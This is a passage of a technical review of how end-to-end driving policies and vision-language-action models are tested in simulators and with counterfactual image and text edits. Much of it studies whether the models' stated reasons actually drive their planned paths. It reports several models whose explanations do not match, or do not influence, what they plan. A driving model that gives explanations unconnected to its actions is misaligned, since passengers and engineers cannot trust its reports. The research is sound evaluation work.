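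NeuroNCAP can't repeat the pedestrian tests because its renderer handles only rigid objects. In its simulations, the other vehicle follows a fixed path and never brakes for the approaching car. Newer tools reconstruct scenes much faster. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that turns a short recording into a simulated scene within seconds. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour.

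### When the rendering itself changes the decision

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested whether rendered images made the policies plan worse. On the original recordings, UniAD's average distance from the human path over 3 seconds was 1.16 m with real images and 1.24 m with rendered ones. For VAD, it rose from 1.01 m to 1.16 m. These differences are small, but as in the fog and noise tests, the average error can stay stable while individual plans change. The distance between the plans for the real and rendered versions of each frame would be a better measure of those changes.

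This check also followed the recorded path, where reconstruction is easiest. In a closed-loop test, the car may move far from that path or come very close to another vehicle, and Ljungbergh and colleagues found visible errors in both situations. The high detection rates in the collision scenarios are therefore better evidence that the policies could interpret the images.

Rendering can strongly affect how a policy drives. *RECAST* (2026) introduces a method that creates a complete 3D vehicle from a single view in a recording, so that it also looks right from other angles. In a test with the policy GTRS-Dense, 34 of 54 drives with these vehicles avoided a collision, compared with 12 of 54 with an older rendering method. The smallest predicted time to a collision averaged 2.2 seconds with the new method, up from 0.8 seconds with the older one.

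The simulator may have distorted the vehicles in the older images too much for the policy to recognise them. The policy may also be too sensitive to details of a vehicle's appearance. The collision rates don't distinguish between these explanations, and fewer collisions don't prove that the newer images are more realistic. But anyone who had seen only the older result would have blamed the policy for many collisions that disappeared with a different rendering.

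Unfamiliar images can also make a policy unstable in general. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared two versions of TransFuser on real images, one trained in CARLA and the other on real recordings. The CARLA version reacted 8.4 times as strongly when a plain grey image replaced the camera image, but its outputs were already 9.5 times as unstable without the replacement. Relative to this instability, the two versions reacted about equally. Similarly, a policy trained on real images might seem to react strongly to an edit in a simulator because its plans are already unstable there.

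*FlowSim* (2026) proposes a simulator that predicts the internal representation a policy's network would compute from its cameras, instead of rendering images. This removes rendering errors, but the predicted representation can have errors of its own, and a person can't check for them by looking at a picture.

### From a single plan to a whole drive

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of letting a policy drive. They rebuilt 421 difficult NAVSIM scenes in the simulator MetaDrive, whose images look artificial but keep lane markings and objects in consistent positions. They found that two more realistic simulators sometimes failed to do this. In DriveArena, the front and rear cameras showed different lane markings, and junctions changed from one moment to the next. HUGSIM produced blurred areas around moving vehicles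 that policies often mistook for obstacles.

The table shows results for 8-second drives with a new plan every half second. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average quality of the driving. Openpilot is an open-source driving system from comma.ai.

| Driver | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human, from the recording | 91.1 | 98.9% |
| Openpilot | 64.8 | 82.2% |
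| LTF | 50.1 | 70.6% |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 61.3% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 37.8 | 59.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 | 45.9% |

DiffusionDriveV2 scores higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM's open-loop test, and it had the fewest collisions and the largest safety gain in the pedestrian-removal test. But it did much worse than DiffusionDrive in this closed-loop test. Responding well to one pedestrian in one frame evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy can complete a route.

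To isolate the effect of the images, Zhao and colleagues gave policies the same recorded moments in different visual styles and kept the car's movement fixed. The plans became much worse. Adding a network that adapted the policies' internal representations to the new images reversed much of this decline, but the policies still had trouble in closed-loop driving.

Zhao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gap to a second cause, which they call objective mismatch. Policies learn to produce a good complete path from a recorded situation, but in closed loop they follow only the first part of each path before planning again. In one experiment, policies drove for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds and chose among their candidate paths using either their own scores or a score calculated from the simulator's data. The simulator-based score worked better, and its advantage grew considerably once the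 drive lasted longer than the 4-second plans.

Some of the advantage probably comes from better information rather than from the training objective, because the simulator's score uses exact road and traffic data that a camera policy has to estimate.

The match between open-loop and closed-loop scores also weakened quickly once drives lasted longer than 4 seconds. The comparison appears to include only five policies, so the exact strength of the link is uncertain. Open-loop error may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that a team at Waymo found that open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures across models of the same type with different training data and computing power, but not across models with different designs.

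Tests on single frames can show what a plan depends on, but not how often the car would crash. Even a 0.2 m shift, well below the 0.5 m threshold in the pedestrian study, may recur in every plan and push the car out of its lane.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of test by starting closed-loop drives from the same frames and recording the distance between drives through the original and edited scenes after each step. Repeated drives through the unedited scene would show how much of this distance comes from run-to-run variation.

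## Whether the stated reason and the plan change together

VLAs output a reason as well as a planned path, so a further test can check whether the two change together. If a model's stated reason for slowing is a cyclist, removing the cyclist from the images should change both the text and the path. The pedestrian-removal test described earlier measured only changes in the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes editing the reasoning text as well. Deleting an important object from the text should change the path in a predictable way, while altering irrelevant words should leave the path unchanged.

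The two tests answer different questions. Let $x$ stand for the images and other inputs and $e$ for random noise. The model first writes a text $c$ and then plans a path $a$:

$$c=h(x,e),\qquad a=g(x,c,e).$$

Removing the cyclist changes the images $x$, which can affect the path directly or through the new text $c$. Editing $c$ while keeping $x$ fixed isolates the effect of the text. If $g$ does not depend on $c$, this edit leaves the path unchanged, but the text and the path can still change together whenever the images change.

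### Editing the model's own text

Manalu and colleagues ran both tests. For the first, they used four VLAs: AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, then passes an internal summary, not the written words, to the network that generates the path. The researchers took the text each model had written for a scene, edited it, fed it back and let the model plan again from the same images. They made five kinds of edit:

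- Deletion leaves the text empty.
- Filler replaces it with meaningless symbols of the same length.
- A swap inserts the decision sentence from another scene.
- A rewrite, by the language model Llama 3.1, changes the decision. For example, nudging left around a truck stopped on the right became nudging right around a truck stopped on the left.
- A negation uses a fixed template to reverse the decision.

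A model might also react to new wording that means the same thing. As a control, Llama therefore paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. If $d_T(s)$ is the plan displacement that edit $T$ causes in scene $s$, the effect of the edit is the paired difference

$$\Delta_T(s)=d_T(s)-d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s).$$

If a rewrite moves the plan by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect is 0.6 m. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the plan moved when they blanked all the cameras. The table gives the average effects in metres. AutoVLA appears twice because the researchers tested it on two sets of recordings.

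| Model and recordings | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negation | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, Physical AI | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, Physical AI | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
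| Alpamayo 1.5, Physical AI | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning: rewrites, swaps and negations. Its responses were 14% to 19% as large as its response to blank cameras. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewrites but barely to swaps or negations. AutoVLA and ORION responded most when the text disappeared or became meaningless. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

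Manalu and colleagues conclude that AutoVLA and ORION depend more on having some text than on its meaning. But AutoVLA may instead depend on the part of its text that describes the scene, and not on the part that justifies the action. The three changes of meaning altered only the justification, while an empty text lacks both parts. Editing only the description would test whether AutoVLA depends on it.

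The paired difference can also miss an effect, because it subtracts distances and ignores direction. If a paraphrase moves the plan 0.3 m to the left and a rewrite moves it 0.3 m to the right, the difference is zero, even though the change in meaning affected the plan. A large difference also doesn't show that the plan followed the new text.

The blank-camera response puts these numbers on a common scale but doesn't show how much a new decision should change the plan. Suppose an edit changes the text from keeping a speed of 10 m/s to stopping. At constant speed, the car would cover 64 m over the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo plan. If it braked at 2 m/s², it would stop after 25 m, and the average gap between the two plans would be about 13.5 m. Nudging left instead of right might move the plan by only a metre or so. An average effect of 0.64 m could therefore mean that Alpamayo 1.5's plans change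 with many small edits of direction, or that most edits have no effect and an occasional instruction to stop has a large one.

### Removing the object named in the text

The second test covered 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The cases differ between models because the object erased in each case was one the model had named as a reason for its action. The researchers kept only single physical objects that they could erase. A detector found the object from its description, a segmentation model traced it through the frames of each camera, and people corrected the outlines. The researchers then erased the object with ObjectClear. In the human ratings described earlier, ObjectClear's lead was largest for removing shadows, reflections and other traces (4.67 out of 5, compared with 3.44 and 3.21).

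The models then wrote a new text and planned a new path from the edited images. The new text never treated the removed object as still present, so the texts evidently depend on the objects they mention. General sensitivity to edited images can't explain this result, because faint camera noise left Alpamayo-R1's text completely unchanged in about 82% of scenes.

The paths did not always match the new text after an edit. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs but did not count them, so the test can't show how common they are. Removing an object of similar size that the text doesn't mention from each scene would show how much the paths change after any edit.

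### Agreement between text and path

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check that needs no edits. They took the scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, and looked at which side its path ended on.

| Model and recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, Physical AI | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |
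| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |

In the two Alpamayo models, the text and the path agreed no more often than chance. They agreed far more often in AutoVLA, but changing the meaning of the text affected AutoVLA's path much less than Alpamayo 1.5's. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that the text influences the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction such as "turn left", which probably influences both its text and its path.

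The low figures for the Alpamayo models may partly reflect road curvature. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that stays in its lane for 60 m ends up 3.6 m to one side of its original heading, so a half-metre nudge the other way would not show in the endpoint. Curvature matters less for full turns, and AutoVLA's left and right paths on DriveLM ended a median of 7.06 m apart.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked Alpamayo 1.5's text and path against the visible road. They collected 150 text–path pairs from simulated drives through reconstructed streets and first judged each text without looking at the path. They rejected 50 texts, 43 of them for claims about the scene that the images didn't support. Texts about lane changes passed less often than the rest, with 16 of 42 accepted.

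Of the 100 remaining texts, 74 matched the path, a much better result than the 46% from the left–right check. However, many of these texts described ordinary actions such as keeping to the lane, and a path that continues along the road matches such a text even if the model never uses the text. Mismatches were still a useful warning, since 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

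### Text changes under noise and fog

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also recorded the model's stated reasons when they tested Alpamayo-R1 with noise, fog and changes in brightness. They applied eight kinds of edit to 1,996 scenes, which gave 15,968 pairs of original and edited scenes. The stated reason changed by at least one word in 5,443 pairs, or 34%. The summed difference between the two plans, explained earlier, averaged 21.8 m when the reason changed and 4.1 m when it didn't. These sums correspond to average gaps of at most 2.7 m and 0.5 m. The correlation between a change in the reason and the size of the difference between the plans was 0.53.

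*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) followed up by examining only the 5,443 pairs whose texts changed. It found almost no correlation (−0.027) between the similarity of the two texts and the distance between the plans. Similarity was the number of words the texts shared divided by the number of distinct words across both. Like the earlier correlation, this one concerns the distance between a model's two plans, not the error against the path the human drove.

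Counting shared words is a poor way to compare meanings. "Slow down for the red light" and "Speed up for the green light" share three of their nine distinct words, a similarity of 0.33. "Brake because the signal is red" has almost the same meaning as the first sentence but a similarity of only 0.20. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't show that the meaning of the text is unrelated to the path. In the original study, a measure based on sentence embeddings had a rank correlation of −0.54 with the distance between plans. But that figure includes the 10,525 pairs with identical texts, so it may largely reflect the difference between changed and unchanged texts.

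The correlation of 0.53 doesn't show that the text affects the path either. Suppose noise hides the car ahead in a third of the scenes. In those scenes the model writes that the lane is clear and plans to drive faster, while in the others nothing changes. Changes in the text and the path would then be perfectly correlated, even if the network that plans the path never used the text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational, since both outputs may come from the same internal features.

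Differences in edit strength can't fully explain the link, because it also appears within each kind of edit, with correlations from 0.38 for the heaviest noise to 0.64 for light fog. But the same amount of fog hides something important more easily in some scenes than in others. Of the changed texts, 71% still gave the same kind of action, so a new stated action can't explain most of the cases where the text and path changed together.

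Random numbers may also contribute. The researchers gave both versions of a scene the same seed, but the model draws random numbers as it writes. If the path generator takes its starting noise from the same sequence, one extra word in the text would give the path different noise, so any change in the text's length could change the plan, regardless of what the words meant. Resetting the seed between the text and the path would rule this out.

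In the original study, Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran the same model with its text cut to a single token, roughly one word. Averaged over clean and edited images, the distance from the human path was 2.06 m with the full text and 2.33 m without it. The difference was largest for lane changes, at 0.91 m. This is better evidence that the text affects the path, but cutting the text also puts the model in a state that may never have occurred in training. The researchers suggest replacing the text with meaningless words of the same length as a further control. When Manalu and colleagues did so, Alpamayo-R1's plan moved only 0.027 m more than under a paraphrase, compared with 0.219 m for deletion. Part of the increase in distance may therefore come from removing the words rather than the reasons they gave.

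### The decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) propose that current training produces models whose plans depend little on their reasoning. Under their "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", the model plans mainly from text inputs that give the car's current motion, past path and route, and its reasoning is a by-product of training.

To test this, they built a training set of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample from accurate data about the scene and the path the human driver then took. The researchers then trained versions of the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with different inputs and outputs. The table gives nuPlan's driving scores, out of 100, for 3-second plans.

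| Version | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route data, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, no motion or route data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Neither the reasoning nor the images improved the scores. This resembles the earlier result that a small network without cameras could match a full driving policy on nuScenes. Here again, the motion data may leave the model little to gain from anything else, including its own text.

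Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one of them uses its own text. The current version of Song and colleagues' paper includes a test that partly answers this objection. While the first model in the table was running, the researchers replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores stayed at 92.4 in open loop and 92.2 in closed loop. If the model had often followed the substituted decisions, its scores should have fallen. The average scores could still miss smaller shifts, and the test had no paraphrase control.

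In another test, Song and colleagues made the motion data conflict with the images by mirroring the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The model had received further training with rewards for accurate plans. In every case they inspected, its reasoning still fitted the images, but its plan followed the mirrored path. For example, the reasoning could correctly support a left turn while the plan was to turn right. The two outputs can therefore depend on different inputs, in which case the reasoning would give no warning of the wrong plan.

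Their measurements of attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input, support the hypothesis less clearly. In the final layer, 27% of the attention during planning went to the motion and route data, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. But in the early and middle layers, the reasoning received more attention than the motion and route data. Attention also doesn't measure influence, since a network can attend to a word without that word changing its plan.

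The hypothesis may not hold for other designs or tasks. The researchers fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters and supplied the motion data as text, which is easy to copy. GPT-4o depended similarly on false motion data, but it had no training for this task. Without motion or route data, the fine-tuned model still scored 79 in closed loop, while the same VLM without driving training scored 37 even with those data. The fine-tuned model could therefore use its images, its reasoning or both when the motion and route data were missing.

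### Questions and paths for altered scenes

A test can also describe a change to the scene in words and leave the images as they are. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 7,285 questions about nuScenes recordings, at four levels. The model has to respond with an answer or a new path. In the examples below, a car is driving through a green light. The last column gives the average accuracy of 13 models.

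| Level | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, discovery | What is influencing the car? | 48.2% |
| R1, association | What tends to go with the car driving on? | 44.4% |
| R2, intervention | What would happen if the light turned red? | 60.2% |
| R3, counterfactual | The car drove on. Would it have done so if the light had been red? | 55.5% |

The questions also distinguish three kinds of road user or object. An active one affects the car's behaviour now, a dormant one could do so within half a second, and a distractor is visible but has no plausible influence. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned these labels and people reviewed them, correcting 46% of the scenes, often because the model had treated a distractor as a cause.

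For 1,000 of the R2 and R3 questions, the benchmark includes a reference path for the altered scene. A language model set the car's position at half-second intervals, and a program checked each position for collisions, distance from the lane and impossible movements. A final audit removed 177 of 1,177 paths. The remaining paths are plausible, but nobody drove them, and a different safe response would count as an error.

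The best model, the general-purpose VLM Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score 45.8%, and four of the 13 models did worse. Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 36.9%, although its language model comes from the Cosmos-Reason family. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong, so a model may score low partly because it no longer answers in the requested format.

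The next table compares these scores with the average distance from the reference path, for six of the models. In the column for the observed scene, the reference path is the one the human drove.

| Model | Questions right | Observed scene | R2 path | R3 path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m | 4.91 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m | 4.73 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 1.96 m |
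| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 1.57 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m | 1.70 m |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 m | 5.07 m | 2.12 m |

Chembu and colleagues report that accuracy on the questions and error in the observed scene are essentially uncorrelated across the 13 models ($r=-0.1$), and conclude that language and planning are decoupled. With so few models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing the R2 answers with the R2 paths would be a more direct test. The published averages for these give a correlation of about 0.3, meaning that models with better answers tended to have slightly larger path errors. This could also be due to chance.

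A correlation across models also can't show whether any single model uses its text. Each model might follow its own reasoning exactly, with some reasoning badly and others drawing paths badly. The path errors also reflect both skills. ORION's error on the R2 paths is large, but so is its error in the observed scene. A better measure would compare a model's planned paths with and without the new premise, and check whether the shift matches the shift in the reference. The R3 paths cover 2 seconds instead of 3, so their errors aren't comparable with the others.

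Since the images still show the original scene, a model that ignores the question's premise may be relying on the cameras, as it was trained to do. Failing to account for a hypothetical red light is a weakness in reasoning, but it doesn't mean that the car would run a real red light.

### By-product, shared cause or occasional influence

The by-product reading best fits ORION and the models trained by Song and colleagues, because false decisions in their text had little or no effect on their plans. Yu and colleagues report that tests with a separate benchmark, VLADriveBench, also involved editing driving models' text and supported the same conclusion about ORION. In those tests, the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 did influence its actions, which agrees with the stronger response that Manalu and colleagues measured.

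For AutoVLA, a shared cause is more likely, because the text usually matches the path but changing the decision in the text moves the path only a little. The text can still help a passenger or engineer predict what the car will do, as long as both outputs respond to the same inputs. It can't be used to control the car, and it may mislead when the inputs conflict, as they did in the test with the mirrored history.

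Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text moved its plan hardly more than a paraphrase did, but a false decision moved it about half a metre more. The model probably gets most of what it needs from the images and other inputs, so true text adds little, though false text can still interfere. The text may also affect the plan only in certain scenes. If following a false instruction moved the plan by 13.5 m, as in the example of the stopping car, one such scene in 21 would produce the average effect of 0.64 m. Chembu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning in a single scene with texts that called for conflicting actions, and its path didn't change, but the text could still affect the plan in other scenes.

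Alpamayo-R1 is harder to classify, because a model that followed stated decisions should have responded to swaps and negations as well as rewrites. A swapped sentence may mention something that isn't in the images, such as a speed bump, so the model may give it less weight. Training that rewards agreement between text and path could explain why Alpamayo 1.5 responds more consistently, but so could its newer language model.

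Averages can't show which scenes matter. Researchers would need to publish each scene's shift, its direction, and the shift that the new text called for. They could also combine the two interventions by removing the cyclist from the images while making the model keep its original text. Suppose the plan is 20 m long with the cyclist in both the images and the text, and 30 m long with the cyclist in neither. If it is 28 m long with the cyclist only in the text, the images account for 8 m of the 10 m change and the new text accounts for the other 2 m.

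## Training models to respond to the right changes

A model that reacts more to a change of light than to a pedestrian may have learned to do so from its training data. Researchers can test this by training two copies of the model on data that differ in one respect, such as whether the images include fog, and comparing the copies on the same scene pairs. Each version needs several training runs because results vary with the random seed. A change in training is an improvement if it raises the flip rate for relevant changes or lowers it for irrelevant ones, without worsening the other rate.

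### Altered images with the same label

The simplest method is to alter something irrelevant in a recorded image and keep the human driver's path as the right answer. For example, if the driver braked for a pedestrian at noon, the researcher can darken the image slightly, keep the braking path and train the model on both versions. Brightness then no longer helps the model predict the path in this scene, but the pedestrian still does. Roelofs and colleagues used the same method when they randomly deleted road users, as described earlier, and it had a modest effect.

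When a researcher alters a training image and keeps its original label, that label must still be correct for the altered image. If the researcher adds dense fog to a clear motorway scene and keeps the recorded speed, the model learns to drive through fog at its clear-weather speed. The method also doesn't directly teach the model to respond to relevant changes, so its decisions can become more consistent in the dark without becoming any more responsive to pedestrians.

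Some methods don't change the training data. *The Constant Eye* (2026) plans from the features of a fixed pretrained network, DINOv3. Other methods adjust the model while it is in use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports that under severe image noise, such adjustment reversed on average only 36.4% of the loss in path accuracy and 30.0% of the rise in collisions across six models. For DiffusionDrive, the figures were 15.0% and 28.6%. These results don't show how the adjusted models respond when a pedestrian appears or disappears.

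### Edited images with a new label

To teach a model to react to a relevant change, researchers must pair the edited image with the new correct answer. The idea is older than current driving models. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) cites 2021 work by Sauer and Geiger in which training on counterfactual images made image classifiers more robust.

*SafetyPairs* (2025) shows the procedure for a simpler task, judging whether an image breaks a written content policy:

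1. A model describes an unsafe image and writes an instruction for a small edit that would make it safe.
2. An image editor carries out the instruction.
3. A VLM answers yes-or-no questions about the result, to confirm that the edit worked.

Training a driving policy on an edited scene requires a new path as the label, but nobody has driven one through that scene. For the training set CounterDrive, *RISE* (2026) takes the path from a generated video. A video generator receives a frame from NAVSIM or nuScenes and a description of an incident, and produces a 10-second clip. Another program works out from the clip how the camera moved, and this movement becomes the car's path. The policy therefore learns to copy whatever the car does in the clip, such as passing 30 cm from a fallen cyclist, unless someone filters it out.

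Failed edits also produce wrong labels. In tests on roadside images, *TrafficImag* (2026) found that the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of removals but only 76.7% of insertions. An inserted vehicle could blend in well but still be in the wrong lane or face the wrong way. If the editor puts a car in the next lane instead of the policy's own lane and the label is still "brake", the policy learns to brake when its lane is clear.

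If every generated image in the training set is labelled "brake", a policy can learn to brake whenever an image looks generated, even if all the labels are correct. The training set therefore also needs generated images that keep their original label, such as a scene with a litter bin added to the pavement.

### A penalty for different plans

The researcher can also penalise the model directly for planning differently after an irrelevant change. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the path a model with parameters $\theta$ plans for image $x$, $a$ the human driver's path and $t(x)$ the altered image. The loss for one scene is

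$$L(\theta)=\lVert f_\theta(x)-a\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(t(x))\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term needs no label, so it can also use recordings without a known right answer.

A model that ignores its input and plans the same path $c$ for every image minimises this second term, because the penalty is $\lambda\lVert c-c\rVert^2=0$, its lowest possible value. Only the first term penalises such a model, and it may do so weakly. Suppose the car should plan 10 m ahead in 1% of the scenes and 20 m in the rest. A model that always plans 20 m is wrong by only 0.1 m on average, although it fails every time a shorter plan is needed.

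Applying the penalty to a relevant change does more damage. Say the right plan is 10 m with a pedestrian in the road and 20 m without her, and someone has wrongly marked the two images as equivalent. If the model plans $u$ metres with her and $v$ without, and both images have labels, training minimises

$$(u-10)^2+(v-20)^2+\lambda(u-v)^2 .$$

The minimum is at $v-u=10/(1+2\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, the gap between the two plans shrinks from 10 m to 3.3 m, and the car plans to drive 13.3 m towards the pedestrian instead of 10 m. This is a simple example of the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in digit classifiers.

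*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses such a penalty with two safeguards. The method simulates sensor faults, such as mud on a LiDAR, and compares the network's predictions for the clean and degraded inputs. Training treats the clean prediction as a fixed target, so the network can't lower the penalty by making its clean prediction worse to match the degraded one. The penalty covers only the parts of the input that the fault left intact. Otherwise, it would penalize the network for treating muddy areas differently, even though another part of the network is supposed to learn that those areas are unreliable. Even with both safeguards, a constant output would bring the penalty to zero.

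Adding relevant pairs to the training can counter this, provided each image comes with its own correct path. If training rewarded any difference between the two plans, a policy could earn the reward by speeding up towards a pedestrian.

### Rewarding agreement between text and path

For VLAs, researchers can also reward a path for matching the text. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first compared 200 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 from before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs. The planned paths often improved even when the text was no better or got worse. They concluded that the text needs its own reward.

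Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move and a named action, then a path of 24 points over 6 seconds. A second model, which they call Pinocchio, checks five links:

- whether the description fits the image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the action follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the action
- whether the path also fits the justification

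To train Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 outputs, some with inserted contradictions, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label every link as consistent or inconsistent. In a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini's labels matched the majority label from four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the links. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87% against Gemini's labels.

During training, the planner produces 16 outputs for each scene and becomes more likely to repeat those with an above-average reward. The reward is

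$$R=-\text{ADE}+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log p_i+R_{\text{format}},$$

where ADE is measured in metres from the human path, $p_i$ is Pinocchio's probability that link $i$ is consistent, and the last term rewards correct formatting. The logarithm makes one broken link very costly. With all five probabilities at 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them falls to 0.01, the sum drops to about −5.0, which costs the planner as much as an extra 4.5 m of path error.

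The table shows results on about 20,000 German scenes, after training on American ones. Every version started from the same planner. The path error is the average displacement error (ADE), and the columns after it show how often Gemini judged the links consistent.

| Reward | Path error | Description fits image | Path fits action | All five links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
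| Path accuracy only | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Text must make the path more likely | 5.55 m | 45.7% | 51.6% | 25.0% |
| Path must be less likely under another manoeuvre's text | 4.20 m | 55.6% | 73.4% | 43.9% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 82.5% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's reward raised full consistency by 18 points compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, but it also increased the path error by about 4%. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. Human judgements of the final outputs would help show whether it does.

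The two rewards designed to make the path depend on the text improved consistency little or not at all. They may still have increased that dependence, since Gemini checked only whether text and path agreed. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even their planner may work out its path without using the text. Rewriting the trained planners' texts and letting them plan again, as Manalu and colleagues did with other VLAs, would test whether the path depends on the text.

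### Hazards inserted into recorded scenes

Foutter and colleagues then tested whether the Pinocchio reward helps in rare situations. They used Gemini to add one hazard to the forward camera image of each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane or a falling cyclist. They then gave Gemini the planner's outputs for the original and edited scenes, without identifying the hazard. Gemini scored the text, the path and their overall consistency from 0 to 2, and only a 2 counted as a success.

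The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the following counts. Alpamayo 1.5's percentages fit 65 scenes rather than 66.

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Consistent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 (18.2%) | 21 (31.8%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Trained on similarity to reference reasoning | 6 (9.1%) | 14 (21.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Trained on path accuracy only | 11 (16.7%) | 16 (24.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
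| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 (16.9%) | 10 (15.4%) | 3 (4.6%) |

In one scene with an inserted cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, but it planned to steer without slowing down. The planner trained on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. The one trained with Pinocchio wrote about the cyclist and braked. In a second scene, with a cyclist on the right of a junction, Alpamayo 1.5 again wrote that it should yield but didn't plan to. The other two planners slowed, but the one trained on path accuracy moved closer to the cyclist, while the one trained with Pinocchio moved away.

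These are selected examples, and the totals are much less clear. The reported 1.6-fold overall improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 is five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The lead on paths alone, 21 scenes against 10, is harder to attribute to chance, but the two models differ in design and training, so it can't be credited to the reward. The fair comparison is with the planner trained on path accuracy, and that gap is only five scenes.

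With Pinocchio, the path responded in at least nine scenes where the text explanation didn't receive full marks. In those scenes, the path evidently could respond without a correct explanation.

Alpamayo 1.5 may also have been at a disadvantage, because the hazard was probably visible in only one of the 16 images it reads by default. None of the models had seen generated images in training. Foutter and colleagues treat the results as a rough indicator of robustness rather than a measure of driving skill.

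The test contains only relevant changes, so a planner that braked for any patch of generated pixels would do well on the path score. Harmless objects painted into the same scenes would serve as a control.

### Matching a VLM's decision to the planner

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Senna-2*, train for agreement between two separate networks. A VLM looks at the front camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, then chooses one of four speed decisions and one of five directions. A diffusion planner receives this decision along with its own camera features and produces the path. The training has three stages:

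1. Both networks learn from about 10,000 hours of human driving. The researchers then freeze the VLM and train the planner to take its decisions as an input.
2. A fixed rule sorts each planned path into a decision category, such as "slow down, go straight". If the category differs from the VLM's decision, both networks train on what the human did. If it matches, neither gets any correction.
3. The system drives in reconstructed street scenes. Training shortens plans that risk a collision and lengthens those that are needlessly slow, then adjusts the VLM's decisions to match the improved paths.

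The loss in the second stage is

$$L=(1-C)\,(L_{\text{plan}}+\gamma L_{\text{VLM}}),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the two networks agree and 0 if they don't, $L_{\text{plan}}$ and $L_{\text{VLM}}$ measure the errors against the human driver, and $\gamma$ is a weight.

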